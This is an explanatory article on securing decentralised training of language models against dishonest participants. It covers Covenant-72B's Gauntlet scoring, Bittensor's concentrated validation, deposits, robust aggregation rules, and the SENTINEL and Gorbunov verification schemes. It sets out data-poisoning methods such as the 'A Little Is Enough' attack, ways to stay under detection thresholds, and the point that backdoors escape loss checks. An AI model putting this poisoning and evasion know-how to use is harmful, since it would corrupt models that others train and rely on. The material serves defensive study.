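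John Douceur of Microsoft Research described this attack in 2002. It is named after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur argued that a large network can't realistically rule the attack out without a central authority to vouch for identities. But it can tie influence to something hard to duplicate. If votes depend on deposited money, for example, an attacker gains nothing by splitting $1,000 among forty names, but whoever has the most money controls the majority.

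### What each way of admitting people costs

With an approved list, an organiser finds out who the applicants are and turns away anyone who applies twice. This takes staff time, excludes people who want to stay anonymous or whom the organiser doesn't know, and lets the organiser refuse anybody. An approved list is also the easiest option to get right. Cruz lists permissionless participation among the later goals for Orion-100B, the largest of the runs described above.

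A network can admit anyone who puts up a deposit, or stake, and confiscate part or all of it if they are caught cheating, which is usually called slashing. This excludes people who have a suitable machine but no spare money, and somebody has to judge who has cheated. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for a decentralised training network, includes slashing. Its developers have tested the code piece by piece but not on a public network with hostile participants.

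A project can also ask for proof of past work. Newcomers then have to work for little or nothing until they have a record, and an attacker can build a good record before doing any harm. On Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant-72B used, registered identities can also pass from one owner to another, so a buyer might acquire a reputation that someone else earned.

Open entry with scoring formally excludes nobody, but someone has to evaluate the submissions, including the worthless ones. The hardware requirement may still keep most people out. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* estimates that the eight B200 GPUs expected of each Covenant-72B participant would cost $240,000 to $320,000 to buy. Renting them is cheaper, but a gaming PC would not meet the requirement.

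### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B let anyone join and used Gauntlet to score participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Most of them worked for Templar AI, the team that became Covenant AI, and one, Jacob Steeves, co-founded Bittensor.

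In each round, every node uploads its update to cloud storage within a short time window. A validator picks a few updates and measures the loss before and after applying each one:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current parameters, Δ is the node's update and D is a random sample of the training data. The step size β is smaller than the learning rate because larger steps gave inconsistent rankings. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after it, the score is 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

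This test alone would reward copying, because all nodes can read one another's updates and a node could resubmit another node's good update. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each node its own portion of data in every round. An update trained on that portion should reduce the loss there more than on random data. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average, μ. If an honest node passes 80 per cent of these comparisons, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update wasn't trained on the copier's portion, so it passes about half the time and μ stays near zero.

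Someone with two names could train one update on both names' portions of the data and submit a slightly altered version under each. Both versions should pass the comparison, and the same work would count twice in the average.

Loss scores vary widely from round to round, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter run the validators could compare only five nodes per round. Gauntlet therefore discards the size of the differences and feeds only the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that works much like chess ratings. A node's overall score is its μ multiplied by its rating. Since μ starts at zero, a newcomer has to build up a record before it earns much.

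The validator also runs fast checks on a larger group of nodes. It checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and it compares a few of each node's parameters with its own to see whether the node has fallen more than about three steps behind. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24 per cent of its earlier value.

A node's pay is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten GPUs would pool them in one node instead of registering ten. If ten separate nodes would each score 1 above the lowest, they would earn ten shares in total. The pooled node would have to score more than √10, or about 3.2, above the lowest to earn more. It is unclear whether pooling improves a score that much. Squaring does not deter an owner from submitting near-copies of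 one strong update under several names, because each copy earns the full squared amount.

The highest-scoring updates enter the average with equal weight, 15 in the earlier run and at most 20 in Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B also scaled updates relative to their median size to keep a single huge update from dominating the average. For example, if five updates have sizes 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and 500, the last makes up 99 per cent of the total before scaling and a fifth after scaling to the median of 1. Scaling doesn't change an update's direction, which can still be harmful.

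Open entry evidently didn't ruin the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which came within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests, though it may have seen up to 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the other. In simulations, Gauntlet's rating correctly favoured a node that processed twice the usual data and marked down one that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither node was trying to do harm. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scores miss, and to a single bad update sent before a node's score can fall. If a validator compared five of the forty nodes in each round, each node would face the loss test only once every eight rounds on average.

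### Who took part in Covenant-72B, and who judged them

About 17 updates entered the model in an average Covenant-72B round, but at least 70 identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one person can also hold several identities, so the true number could be lower than 70. Participation was lower than the schedule assumed, so the team had to hold the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to give the run time to reach its token target.

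Judging was much more concentrated. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and validators, who put up stake. A procedure called Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake. taostats' *Subnet Metagraph*, a table of blockchain data, listed 256 registered identities on Covenant's subnet on 7 March 2026, around the time the model came out. Only three validators were earning anything, and one of them received 92 per cent of their total earnings and held about 92 per cent of their combined stake.

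That validator probably decided what went into the model. In the earlier run, Lidin and colleagues let the validator with the most stake supply both the checkpoints and the list of accepted nodes. They said later versions could decentralise this, but their account of Covenant-72B also describes a single validator choosing the updates, and doesn't identify its operator. According to CVJ.ch's *Bittensor und TAO*, the underlying blockchain runs under the Opentensor Foundation's control and uses proof of authority, which means only approved machines may add records. Steeves gave the foundation as his affiliation in the Gauntlet paper.

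On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling the network in practice and suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves's first public replies did not address the claims, and BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed them. If the accusations are true, one person could stop payments to everyone in the run, however fairly Gauntlet scored them.

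Steeves soon proposed a kind of deposit for organisers, in which a subnet's owner could lock up tokens for a fixed period to show commitment, according to TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction*. One critic objected that disgruntled miners (Bittensor's term for the nodes that do the work) might use the scheme to remove an owner.

He also replaced Covenant's training system with a contest called Teutonic. Miners worked separately to improve the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only if its loss was clearly lower on text that neither side could choose. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels between 2 June and 10 August 2026, according to the published model's description, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The significance level was 0.001, so luck should account for about two of those wins.

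Such a contest is a good defence against Sybil attacks, since an attacker can't beat the best model by submitting many copies of it. But most of the losers' work is wasted, and every miner needs enough hardware to train the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes the opposite change on another Bittensor subnet, where the organisers replaced winner-takes-all rewards with pay in proportion to measured work, so that miners could train one model together.

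The Teutonic model has 8.6 billion parameters and averages 62.3 per cent on eleven tests, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced these scores, and its makers haven't named the training data or said whether that data included test questions. Bittensor survived the split. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release, reports that more than 70 subnet teams attended a conference in Montreal in late September.

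### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a node gains g each time it cheats undetected. With probability p it is caught, in which case it gains nothing and loses its stake, S. Its expected profit from cheating once is:

(1 − p)g − pS

This is negative when

S > g(1 − p)/p.

At $3.75 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs cost $10 for a 20-minute round, so a node that skips the work saves $10. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the stake has to be more than $10 × 0.95/0.05 = $190. A node that cheats in every round gets away with it 19 times on average before it is caught, which saves it $190.

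| Chance of being caught | Stake needed to deter a $10 gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than $990 |
| 5% | More than $190 |
| 12.5% (one round in eight) | More than $70 |
| 50% | More than $10 |

The probability p has to account for checks that miss cheating. If validators check 5 per cent of the work, perhaps by replaying it, but catch only half of the cheating they examine, p is 2.5 per cent and the stake must exceed $390. The network also has to hold the stake until the check is finished, or a cheating participant can withdraw it first.

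Stakes of $190 for each of the forty nodes total $7,600, which is very little compared with the price of data-centre GPUs, so deposits are a cheap way to discourage people from skipping work. Gauntlet, as Lidin and colleagues describe it, requires stake only from validators. A training node instead risks losing its rating and, with it, future pay. That loss can replace S in the formula, but it shrinks as the run nears its end, so the deterrent is weakest when the final model is taking shape. A deposit held until after the last checks would avoid this.

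### Where deterrence fails

The formula assumes that a cheat wants the network's money. A rival company might instead value the failure of a run at $1 million, and with a 5 per cent chance of being caught, only a stake of more than $19 million would deter it. Someone planting a backdoor might face almost no chance of being caught by a loss score, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary text, so no affordable stake would deter them.

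Participants can also score well without doing the work the project needs. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that miners "broke" the first version of Crusades, a contest that Covenant set up, within a day. Gauntlet's loss test rewards whatever lowers the loss immediately, so participants may tune their settings for that, even if other settings would eventually produce a better model. Good work may also earn little. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of nearly two years of data from all active subnets, found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance scores were only weakly rewarded. This is partly by design for validators, but it is a poor result for a network presented as paying for quality.

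Validators can cheat too. If validators with most of the stake agree to favour certain nodes, the rest can't outvote them, and a validator with 92 per cent of the stake can do this alone. According to CVJ.ch, Bittensor has temporarily encrypted validators' scores since 2024 so that validators can't copy one another. This stops lazy validators from copying scores, but they can still agree on scores in private. If training nodes also pay deposits, a corrupt validator can threaten to have an honest node's deposit confiscated.

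Honest nodes can lose money even when the validators are honest. Suppose checks wrongly fail 2 per cent of good work. A node that validators check in 5 per cent of rounds would lose its $190 stake about six times in a run as long as Covenant-72B's, or roughly $1,180. Checking twice as often would allow a stake of $90, but false alarms would double and the node would still lose about $1,110. Repeating every failed check before taking the stake would cut the loss much further, to about $24, if the two errors were independent. They might well not be, since a GPU that rounds numbers differently from the validator's could fail both times.

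## Combining contributions when some are hostile

Deposits and scores don't stop a saboteur who is willing to lose both, so the network must also combine updates in a way that limits the harm one participant can do.

Averaging does not limit how far one hostile node can move the result. Suppose five nodes each propose a change to the same parameter. Four send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −96. The mean is −18.4, so the parameter moves a long way in the wrong direction. The fifth node could have produced any mean m by sending 5m − 4. The median, the middle value when the five are in order, is 1.0.

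Gauntlet scales updates to their median size, which would shrink the −96 to −1 and give a mean of 0.6. That is much better than −18.4, but one node in five would still remove 40 per cent of the change.

### Replacements for the average

The coordinate-wise median applies the same idea to each parameter separately:

vⱼ = median(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is node i's value for parameter j. If fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest, every vⱼ lies within the range of the honest nodes' values. The combined update may still match no single node's update, since each value can come from a different node.

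Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, keeps updates whole. It gives each one a score:

s(i) = the sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

The designers allow for f dishonest nodes. Krum then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. In the example, f = 1 and each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01, and the update of −96 scores about 18,800. The proof behind Krum requires n > 2f + 2. Krum's drawback is that a group of 40 nodes would discard the work of 39 in every round.

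Centred clipping, from Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi (2020), starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and repeatedly corrects it:

v ← v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

An update within a distance τ of v counts in full, and a more distant one counts as if it were only τ away. With τ = 0.5 and a first guess of 1.0, the five updates give 0.9 after one pass and settle at 0.875. Replacing −96 with −96 million would not change these results. With a very large τ, the rule gives the ordinary mean, and with a very small τ it gives the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

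| Rule | Result for the five updates | Dishonest nodes it tolerates | Out of forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −18.4 | None | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | 19 |
| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 | 18 |
| Centred clipping (τ = 0.5) | 0.875 | Up to a tenth, in the proof | 4 |

"Tolerates" means only that the error has a limit, and that limit can be large. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) restates the guarantee for centred clipping. After many passes, the expected squared error is at most 4,000 × δ × V, where δ is the dishonest share and V is the largest expected squared distance between two honest updates. With four dishonest nodes in forty, the limit is 400V, so the result could be twenty times as far from the honest average as honest updates are from one another. Such constants are usually pessimistic, but the proof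 does not guarantee that the model will work well.

### A little is enough

These rules limit the influence of updates that stand out. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg described how to cheat without standing out. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values, for instance by computing some honest gradients themselves. Then they all send the same value:

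μ − zσ

They choose z small enough that plenty of honest nodes lie further out than they do.

Suppose the forty-node group uses the median. The four attackers need 17 honest values below their own, because 17 and four make 21, a majority of forty. If the 36 honest values follow a normal distribution, about 17 of them lie more than 0.07σ below the mean. The attackers can therefore set z to 0.07, and their value becomes the median. Eighteen attackers would need only three honest values below their own, and could set z to 1.1.

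A shift of 0.07σ can reverse an update, because honest gradients for a single parameter often vary far more between nodes than their average differs from zero. If μ is 0.05 and σ is 1, the median becomes −0.02 and the parameter moves the wrong way. The attackers also push in the same direction every round, so after 100 rounds their shifts add up to 7σ, while the median's random errors, which partly cancel, add up to about 2σ.

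The same four updates would have shifted a plain average by only 0.007σ, so a robust rule can make this attack worse. Baruch and colleagues found that the attack did more harm to median-based and clipping rules than to a plain average. In experiments by Gorbunov and colleagues, centred clipping was likewise more sensitive to the attack when the clipping was stronger, which brings the rule closer to a median.

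### What no rule can remove

The attack is harder to detect when honest nodes hold different kinds of data. In a group of hospitals, one might treat mostly children and another mostly the elderly, so their honest updates differ systematically and a false update is harder to distinguish from an unusual one. Robust rules can also discard the contributions of honest nodes with unusual data. If 32 nodes send 0 for some parameter and eight nodes with French text send 1, the median is 0 and the French text has no effect on that parameter. Gauntlet also gives each node its own portion of data, but if the portions are random samples of one large collection, they differ mostly by chance.

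No rule can remove all the error. Suppose 36 nodes send 0 and four send 1. The right answer is 0.1 if all forty are honest and 0 if the four are cheating. The coordinator sees the same forty numbers in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues proved more generally that for any rule there are honest updates and attacks that make the expected squared error at least proportional to δV. Centred clipping has an error of the same form, so a better rule could only reduce the constant of 4,000.

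Hostile contributions are easier to spot if each node sends a running average of its recent gradients, because much of the random variation between honest nodes cancels. If the average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and the gradients' errors are independent, its standard deviation is about 23 per cent of a single gradient's. Averaging doesn't remove variation caused by systematic differences in the nodes' data, which pers
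ists from round to round.

### Sparse updates make the rules harder to use

This older work mostly concerns nodes that send complete gradients after every step. Covenant-72B's nodes sent 1.56 per cent of a pseudo-gradient after thirty steps. It is uncertain how well the rules would protect a language model trained that way, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would work unchanged.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that the copies of the model drift further apart when they take more inner steps between exchanges. By the argument above, this added variation among honest nodes lets attackers distort the combined result more.

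Compression causes a more basic problem for the median. If forty nodes each picked 1.56 per cent of positions independently, an average of 0.6 nodes would send a value for any given position. The median at a position is zero unless at least half of the nodes chose that position. Real nodes will choose some of the same positions, but a coordinate-wise median would still set most of the update to zero.

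Krum has a different weakness. Suppose the honest updates are at right angles to one another and each has length 1. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, but only 1 between any of them and an update of all zeros. If the four attackers send zeros, each of their updates scores 31 and each honest one scores 64. Krum would choose zeros because their score is lower, and the model would stop learning. The attack fails only if honest updates are fairly similar, with a cosine similarity above about 0.54 (1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles).

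Discarding messages also does more harm here, because a SparseLoCo node deletes from its buffer whatever it has sent. If the coordinator discards the message, that part of the node's work never reaches the model.

Centred clipping may hold up best. If it starts from zero and stops after one pass, it only limits the length of each update, much as Gauntlet's scaling does. This limit blocks the −96 but not the patient attacker.

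Recent experiments cover parts of the problem. *SENTINEL*, the Pluralis paper on pipelines, cites a 2024 method by Ahmad Rammal and colleagues that combines robust aggregation with compression. It also reports a test in which Krum replaced ordinary averaging within each stage of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The final loss was 3.87, against 3.83 in a comparable run without Krum, so Krum raised the loss only slightly. But the attackers in that test tampered with the signals passing between stages, not with the updates that Krum combined, so the test does not show how well Krum protects against hostile updates.

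### Nodes that check one another

Gorbunov and colleagues didn't rely on the combining rule alone. Their protocol uses centred clipping to limit the damage while the nodes find and expel whoever is causing it. It needs no trusted server, but it assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest and that everyone can read all the training data. Each step goes as follows:

1. A public random seed determines each node's batch, so anyone can repeat its calculation. The node computes its gradient.
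2. It cuts the gradient into n pieces and publishes a hash of each. From then on it can't change the gradient unnoticed.
3. Node j collects everybody's piece number j, combines the pieces by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The nodes draw a random number together. Each publishes the hash of a secret random string and reveals the string only once all the hashes are out. The strings combine into one number that nobody could predict.
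5. That number selects a few validators, the nodes they will check, and a random direction for testing the arithmetic in step 3.

The arithmetic test works because, once centred clipping has settled, the clipped differences between the updates and the result add up to zero. In the earlier example the result was 0.875, and the differences are 0.125, 0.225, 0.025, 0.125 and −0.5. If the node doing the combining had reported 0.5 instead, they would add up to 1.4. When the model has millions of parameters, each node publishes only the component of its clipped difference along the random direction, and everyone checks that these numbers add up to zero. The combining node committed to its result before anyone knew the direction, so it couldn't choose an error that the test would miss.

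Accomplices could publish false numbers to make the sum come out right, which is one reason for validators. A validator skips its own training for a step, repeats another node's calculation and compares the hashes. If the hashes differ, it accuses that node, and all the nodes repeat the calculation. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

Sometimes only one node can detect another's misbehaviour, for example when a node sends nothing to one particular neighbour. That neighbour can have the node banned, but only if it is banned too. In a group of 36 honest and four dishonest nodes, the dishonest ones could abuse this rule to remove four honest nodes, but they would also be banned, leaving 32 honest nodes.

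The checks add little traffic. Each node sends and receives on the order of d + n² numbers per step, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of nodes, compared with d for ordinary averaging. For forty nodes, n² is 1,600, which is negligible next to eight billion parameters. Validation adds more overhead, because validators aren't training. With one validator per step in the forty-node group, an attacker would face an honest check about once every 43 steps.

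### Almost half the nodes malicious

Gorbunov and colleagues first tested the protocol on a small image classifier with 16 nodes, seven of them malicious. The attackers followed the protocol for 1,000 steps, then sent reversed gradients, stale gradients or several other kinds of false data. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Centred clipping and two kinds of median, each running on a trusted server without the checks, failed against most of the attacks. The coordinate-wise median failed to train the model even when there was no attack.

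They then trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, with four validators at each step. The nodes banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to normal after about 150 steps.

The recovery is impressive with 48 per cent of the machines hostile, but it comes from one run for each of two attacks, reversed gradients and large gradients in a random direction. Both attacks are easy to spot. Gorbunov and colleagues left "A Little Is Enough" out of the ALBERT tests because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step, which is hard to do efficiently on real machines. An attacker could avoid that round by estimating the honest values from its own gradients, with some loss of accuracy.

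A larger budget would not be enough on its own to apply the protocol to a run like Covenant-72B. A validator would have to repeat thirty training steps instead of one, starting from optimiser averages and a buffer that SparseLoCo nodes never share. The two machines would also have to produce exactly the same bits for their hashes to match.

### How a newcomer earns a vote

The basic protocol starts with a fixed list of nodes. For open runs, Gorbunov and colleagues propose a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes, but the others use its work only to check it. It becomes a full member after randomly chosen validators have approved T of its gradients, and is banned for a single missing or false hash. At most half as many newcomers as full members can be on probation at once, and the rest have to queue.

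This makes Sybil attacks expensive. Suppose an attacker has one GPU and two names, and does the real work for the first name with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p. The expected number of names that pass is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

For T greater than 1, the expected number is largest when p is 0 or 1, so the attacker does best by using the whole GPU to support one name. If T is 20 and the attacker splits the GPU evenly, the expected number is about 0.000002. The people behind the four dishonest nodes could register forty more names, but without more GPUs they would end up with about four full members. They might get slightly more, since dishonest nodes can approve one another without doing the checks and use the time saved to support another name.

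Honest newcomers must also serve probation, which takes about 400 steps of work that doesn't improve the model when T is 20 and there are forty nodes and two validators per step. A banned attacker can return under a new name by serving probation again, so an open run can never permanently exclude attackers. Gorbunov and colleagues offer the scheme as a heuristic, without the convergence proofs they give for a fixed list. The scheme also ties influence to computing power, which a wealthy attacker can rent.

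### Pipelines have nothing to average

In pipeline training, robust aggregation rules can protect the averaging of parameters within a stage but not the activations passed between stages, because nodes in the same stage process different text and their activations are not expected to match.

Hostile contributions can severely damage training. *SENTINEL* describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose loss after 5,000 steps was 3.82 without attacks. When some nodes sent zeros instead of activations, the loss was 11.76. A model that gives all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability has that same loss, so the attacked model had learned nothing. The loss was 7.68 when the nodes sent activations from 100 steps earlier, and also when they sent noise with a plausible mean and spread, an attack modelled on "A Little Is Enough".

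Doing all the work twice would expose these attacks but halve the speed. Pluralis instead proposes to place verifiers, computers that the organiser trusts, between the stages. The verifiers watch the traffic for values that look unusual, without repeating any work.

For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

m ← βm + (1 − β) × (the average of this step's activations across the stage's nodes)

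It keeps another for the gradients on their way back. With β = 0.9 for activations, the average mostly reflects the last ten steps or so. The verifier then compares each node's output with the running average from the step before, using four measures of distance:

- the mean absolute difference
- the squared difference after putting both sets of values on the same scale
- the share of values with the opposite sign
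- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along random directions

The verifier sets the threshold for each measure using recent distances. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of those distances fall. The verifier flags a node if its distance is at least k(q₃ − q₁) away from q₂. For example, if the three values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, it flags any distance of 0.7 or less, or 1.3 or more. The verifier keeps adjusting k to hold the false alarm rate near a chosen level, such as 1 per cent.

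A flag on any measure counts as a violation, and five violations get a node banned. A distance more than 100 times over the threshold leads to an immediate ban. After 100 clean steps in a row, the node's violation count falls by one. An attacker could therefore cheat once every 101 steps indefinitely, though it would gain little from the attacks that the verifier flags.

Bad activations also distort the output of every later stage, which could cause verifiers to flag honest nodes. When a verifier flags a node, it notifies the verifiers of later stages, and they stop counting violations for that part of the batch. During the backward pass, they send the affected nodes the running average of the gradient instead of the real gradient. Training continues, and the attacker can't tell from the traffic that it has been detected.

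### What the verifiers caught and missed

*SENTINEL* measures success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of bans that hit attackers) with recall (the share of attackers that were banned). In the basic tests, 128 nodes trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and a quarter of the nodes in each attacked stage were malicious. Scores were 94 to 100 per cent for most attacks on activations. They were 87 to 90 per cent when attackers used several kinds of attack at once and made up three of every eight nodes.

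The verifiers almost completely missed attacks that flipped the signs of gradients. On two of the three datasets, they made no bans for any of the four versions of the attack. The worst attack that escaped detection raised the loss from 3.82 in the clean run to 3.99, which lowered the typical probability of the correct next token by 16 per cent, although *SENTINEL* argues that such attacks do negligible harm.

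The largest test used a model with four billion parameters and 176 nodes. According to the paper's introduction, F1 scores were consistently above 90 per cent, but this test scored 79.6. Only one ban in twenty was of an honest node, but nearly a third of the attackers were never caught. The loss was 3.71, against 3.67 without attacks, so the missed attackers did limited damage.

Pluralis simulated the 176 nodes on eight GPUs, however, and trained the model on only about half a billion tokens. A more realistic test trained the smaller model on 128 rented cloud machines under a mixture of attacks. The attacks disrupted training when the verifiers were off, but training continued when they were on.

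Settings that work for one model may fail for another. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the verifiers caught none of the nodes that added noise to their activations. When nodes sent old activations instead, the verifiers banned all the attackers, but five out of every eight bans were of honest nodes. Pluralis attributes this to limited tuning. In a real network, it isn't easy to tune the detector against attackers that haven't appeared yet.

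Pluralis tested attackers who know the method, keep the same running average and gradually drift away from it. The verifiers caught all of them. A more careful attacker could stay just below the threshold. The paper's convergence theorem allows for this and limits the damage to an amount that grows with the threshold and with the factor by which later stages amplify a disturbance. If each of 14 later stages enlarged the disturbance by half, that factor would be about 290.

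### What the verifiers depend on

All traffic between stages has to pass through the verifiers, so they must be trusted too. Pluralis estimates that each verifier costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a node with a GPU. But Pluralis has since tested sending activations directly between nodes, which leaves no place for a verifier, so a network may have to choose between speed and verification.

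In all the tests, the nodes in the first stage and the last two were honest. An attacker in those stages could corrupt the input or the loss, leaving the verifiers with no reliable data to compare. If the forty-node group, with its eight stages of five nodes, met the same condition, people it trusts would have to run 15 nodes.

Verification also begins only after honest nodes have run a warm-up, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps. The organiser therefore needs enough hardware to run the whole model alone, though slowly. Pluralis gives the example of 40 trusted nodes that start a run and 280 public ones that join later. This plan is reasonable for a company, but not for volunteers who pooled their machines because none of them could hold the model alone.

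The most fragile assumption is that every stage has an honest majority. If more than half of a stage's nodes look suspicious at once, the verifier treats this as a change in the data and clears them all. The experiments guaranteed an honest majority by fixing the number of attackers in each stage, which isn't possible in a real network because no one knows which nodes are attackers.

Pluralis offers a formula for random assignment. With p stages of d nodes each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of attackers is no more than

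dp/2 − p√((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages of eight nodes and ε = 0.05, this comes to −13, so the formula guarantees nothing for the network that Pluralis tested. For the guarantee to hold with a quarter of nodes dishonest, each stage would need 47 nodes. The formula is cautious, but if each node in the 13 unprotected stages has a one in four chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of those stages lacks an honest majority is still 79 per cent.

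The forty-node group is safer because it has only four attackers. Random assignment puts three or more of them in the same five-node stage about 3 per cent of the time.

The verifiers don't check the averaging of parameters within a stage, so the group would need a robust rule there as well, even with an honest majority everywhere. With five nodes in a stage, Krum's proof covers only one dishonest node.

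## Checking a node's work by running part of it again

Robust averaging rules and Pluralis's verifiers both rely on bad contributions standing out, so an attacker can evade them by staying close to what honest nodes send. That doesn't work against a checker that repeats the node's step from the same parameters, optimiser state and data, then compares the results. Repeating every step would double the run's computation, so most schemes repeat only a random sample.

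### How much to repeat

Suppose a checker replays each step with probability p and always notices a false one. If a node falsifies k steps, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Chance of catching the node at 1% replay | Replay needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 0.3% |

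For a given p, the chance of catching a node depends on how many false steps it takes, not on the length of the run. Sampling therefore works well against laziness, because a node has to skip work many times to save much money. It works especially well if the node has a deposit to lose. It also works against the attack in "A Little Is Enough", which shifts the result slightly in every round. It works badly against an attack that needs only one step, such as a single huge false update. Scaling or clipping the updates helps, because the attacker then has to spread the damage over many rounds, which gives the checker many chances to catch it.

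The node must commit to its result before it learns whether anyone will check it. Otherwise it could do the work honestly only when it expects a check. Publishing a hash of the result is enough, as in the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues. The node must also commit to its starting state, or it could invent an update and then look for starting optimiser averages that would have produced it.

In the forty-node group, one trusted machine as fast as the others could replay a fortieth of the work. A node that faked every round would be caught after 40 rounds on average, which is 14 hours at Covenant-72B's pace. Moving the data is harder than repeating the computation. With SparseLoCo, the checker needs the node's private buffer and its optimiser averages, and the averages alone would take 85 minutes to upload over the group's links. The node also has to save a copy of this data before each round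 and keep it until the checker either requests it or skips that round.

### Why honest machines disagree

Even if both machines run the computation correctly, their results may differ. Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The machine rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

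Real formats can be just as coarse. The 16-bit format bf16, common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits.

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial totals. The split, and so the rounding error, depends on the number of cores, the memory, the software version and the number of GPUs sharing the work. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) write in *TOPLOC* that the worst errors come from subtracting nearly equal numbers. Most of the digits cancel, and what remains can be a rounding error on one machine and exactly zero on another.

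A single differing bit changes the whole hash, so a network that compares hashes would ban honest nodes whose results differ slightly because they run on a different GPU model. In training, these differences also grow from step to step.

### Tolerating differences or removing them

The checker can accept any result that is close enough to its own. The threshold has to allow for rounding differences between honest GPUs, so falsifications no larger than those differences also pass. An attacker who pushes in the same direction at every step can make these small changes add up over thousands of steps. A narrower threshold limits the attacker to smaller changes but fails more honest nodes.

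The alternative is bitwise reproducibility, which means the same program gives exactly the same bits on different hardware. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe RepOps, a library for this. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on other people's computers.

In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps adds these products one after another, always in the same order. The entries don't affect one another, so a GPU can still compute thousands of them at once, in any order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, whose results can otherwise differ between GPUs.

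This makes less use of the GPU's ability to work in parallel. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch's standard routines on Nvidia hardware and measured this much extra time:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
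| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning only) |

For large matrix multiplications alone, the paper reports an overhead of about 35 per cent on a T4 and 60 to 70 per cent on an RTX 3090, a gaming card. These figures don't match its introduction, which gives an overhead of under 30 per cent.

The slowdown would probably be larger in a real run. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers so far and was compared with 32-bit PyTorch, whereas most large runs do their multiplications at 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 19.5 trillion at full 32-bit precision. RepOps also works on only one GPU at a time. The eight-billion-parameter model was too large to train in full on any single GPU in the test, so the forty-node group couldn't use RepOps yet.

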